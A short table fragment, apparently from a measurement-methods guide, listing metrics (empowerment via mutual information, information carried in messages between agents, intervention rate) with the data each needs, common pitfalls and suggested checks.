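| Mutual information, empowerment | States, varied actions and later states | Rarely | Too high in small samples; association without influence | Use fewer categories, shuffled data and random choices |
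| Information in messages between agents | Sources, messages and model probabilities | No | A ceiling set by the number of documents | Use more documents; remove or swap messages in a replay |
| Intervention rate | Each intervention and its reason | Only with an added field | Supervisors who miss errors | Plant errors and count how many staff catch |
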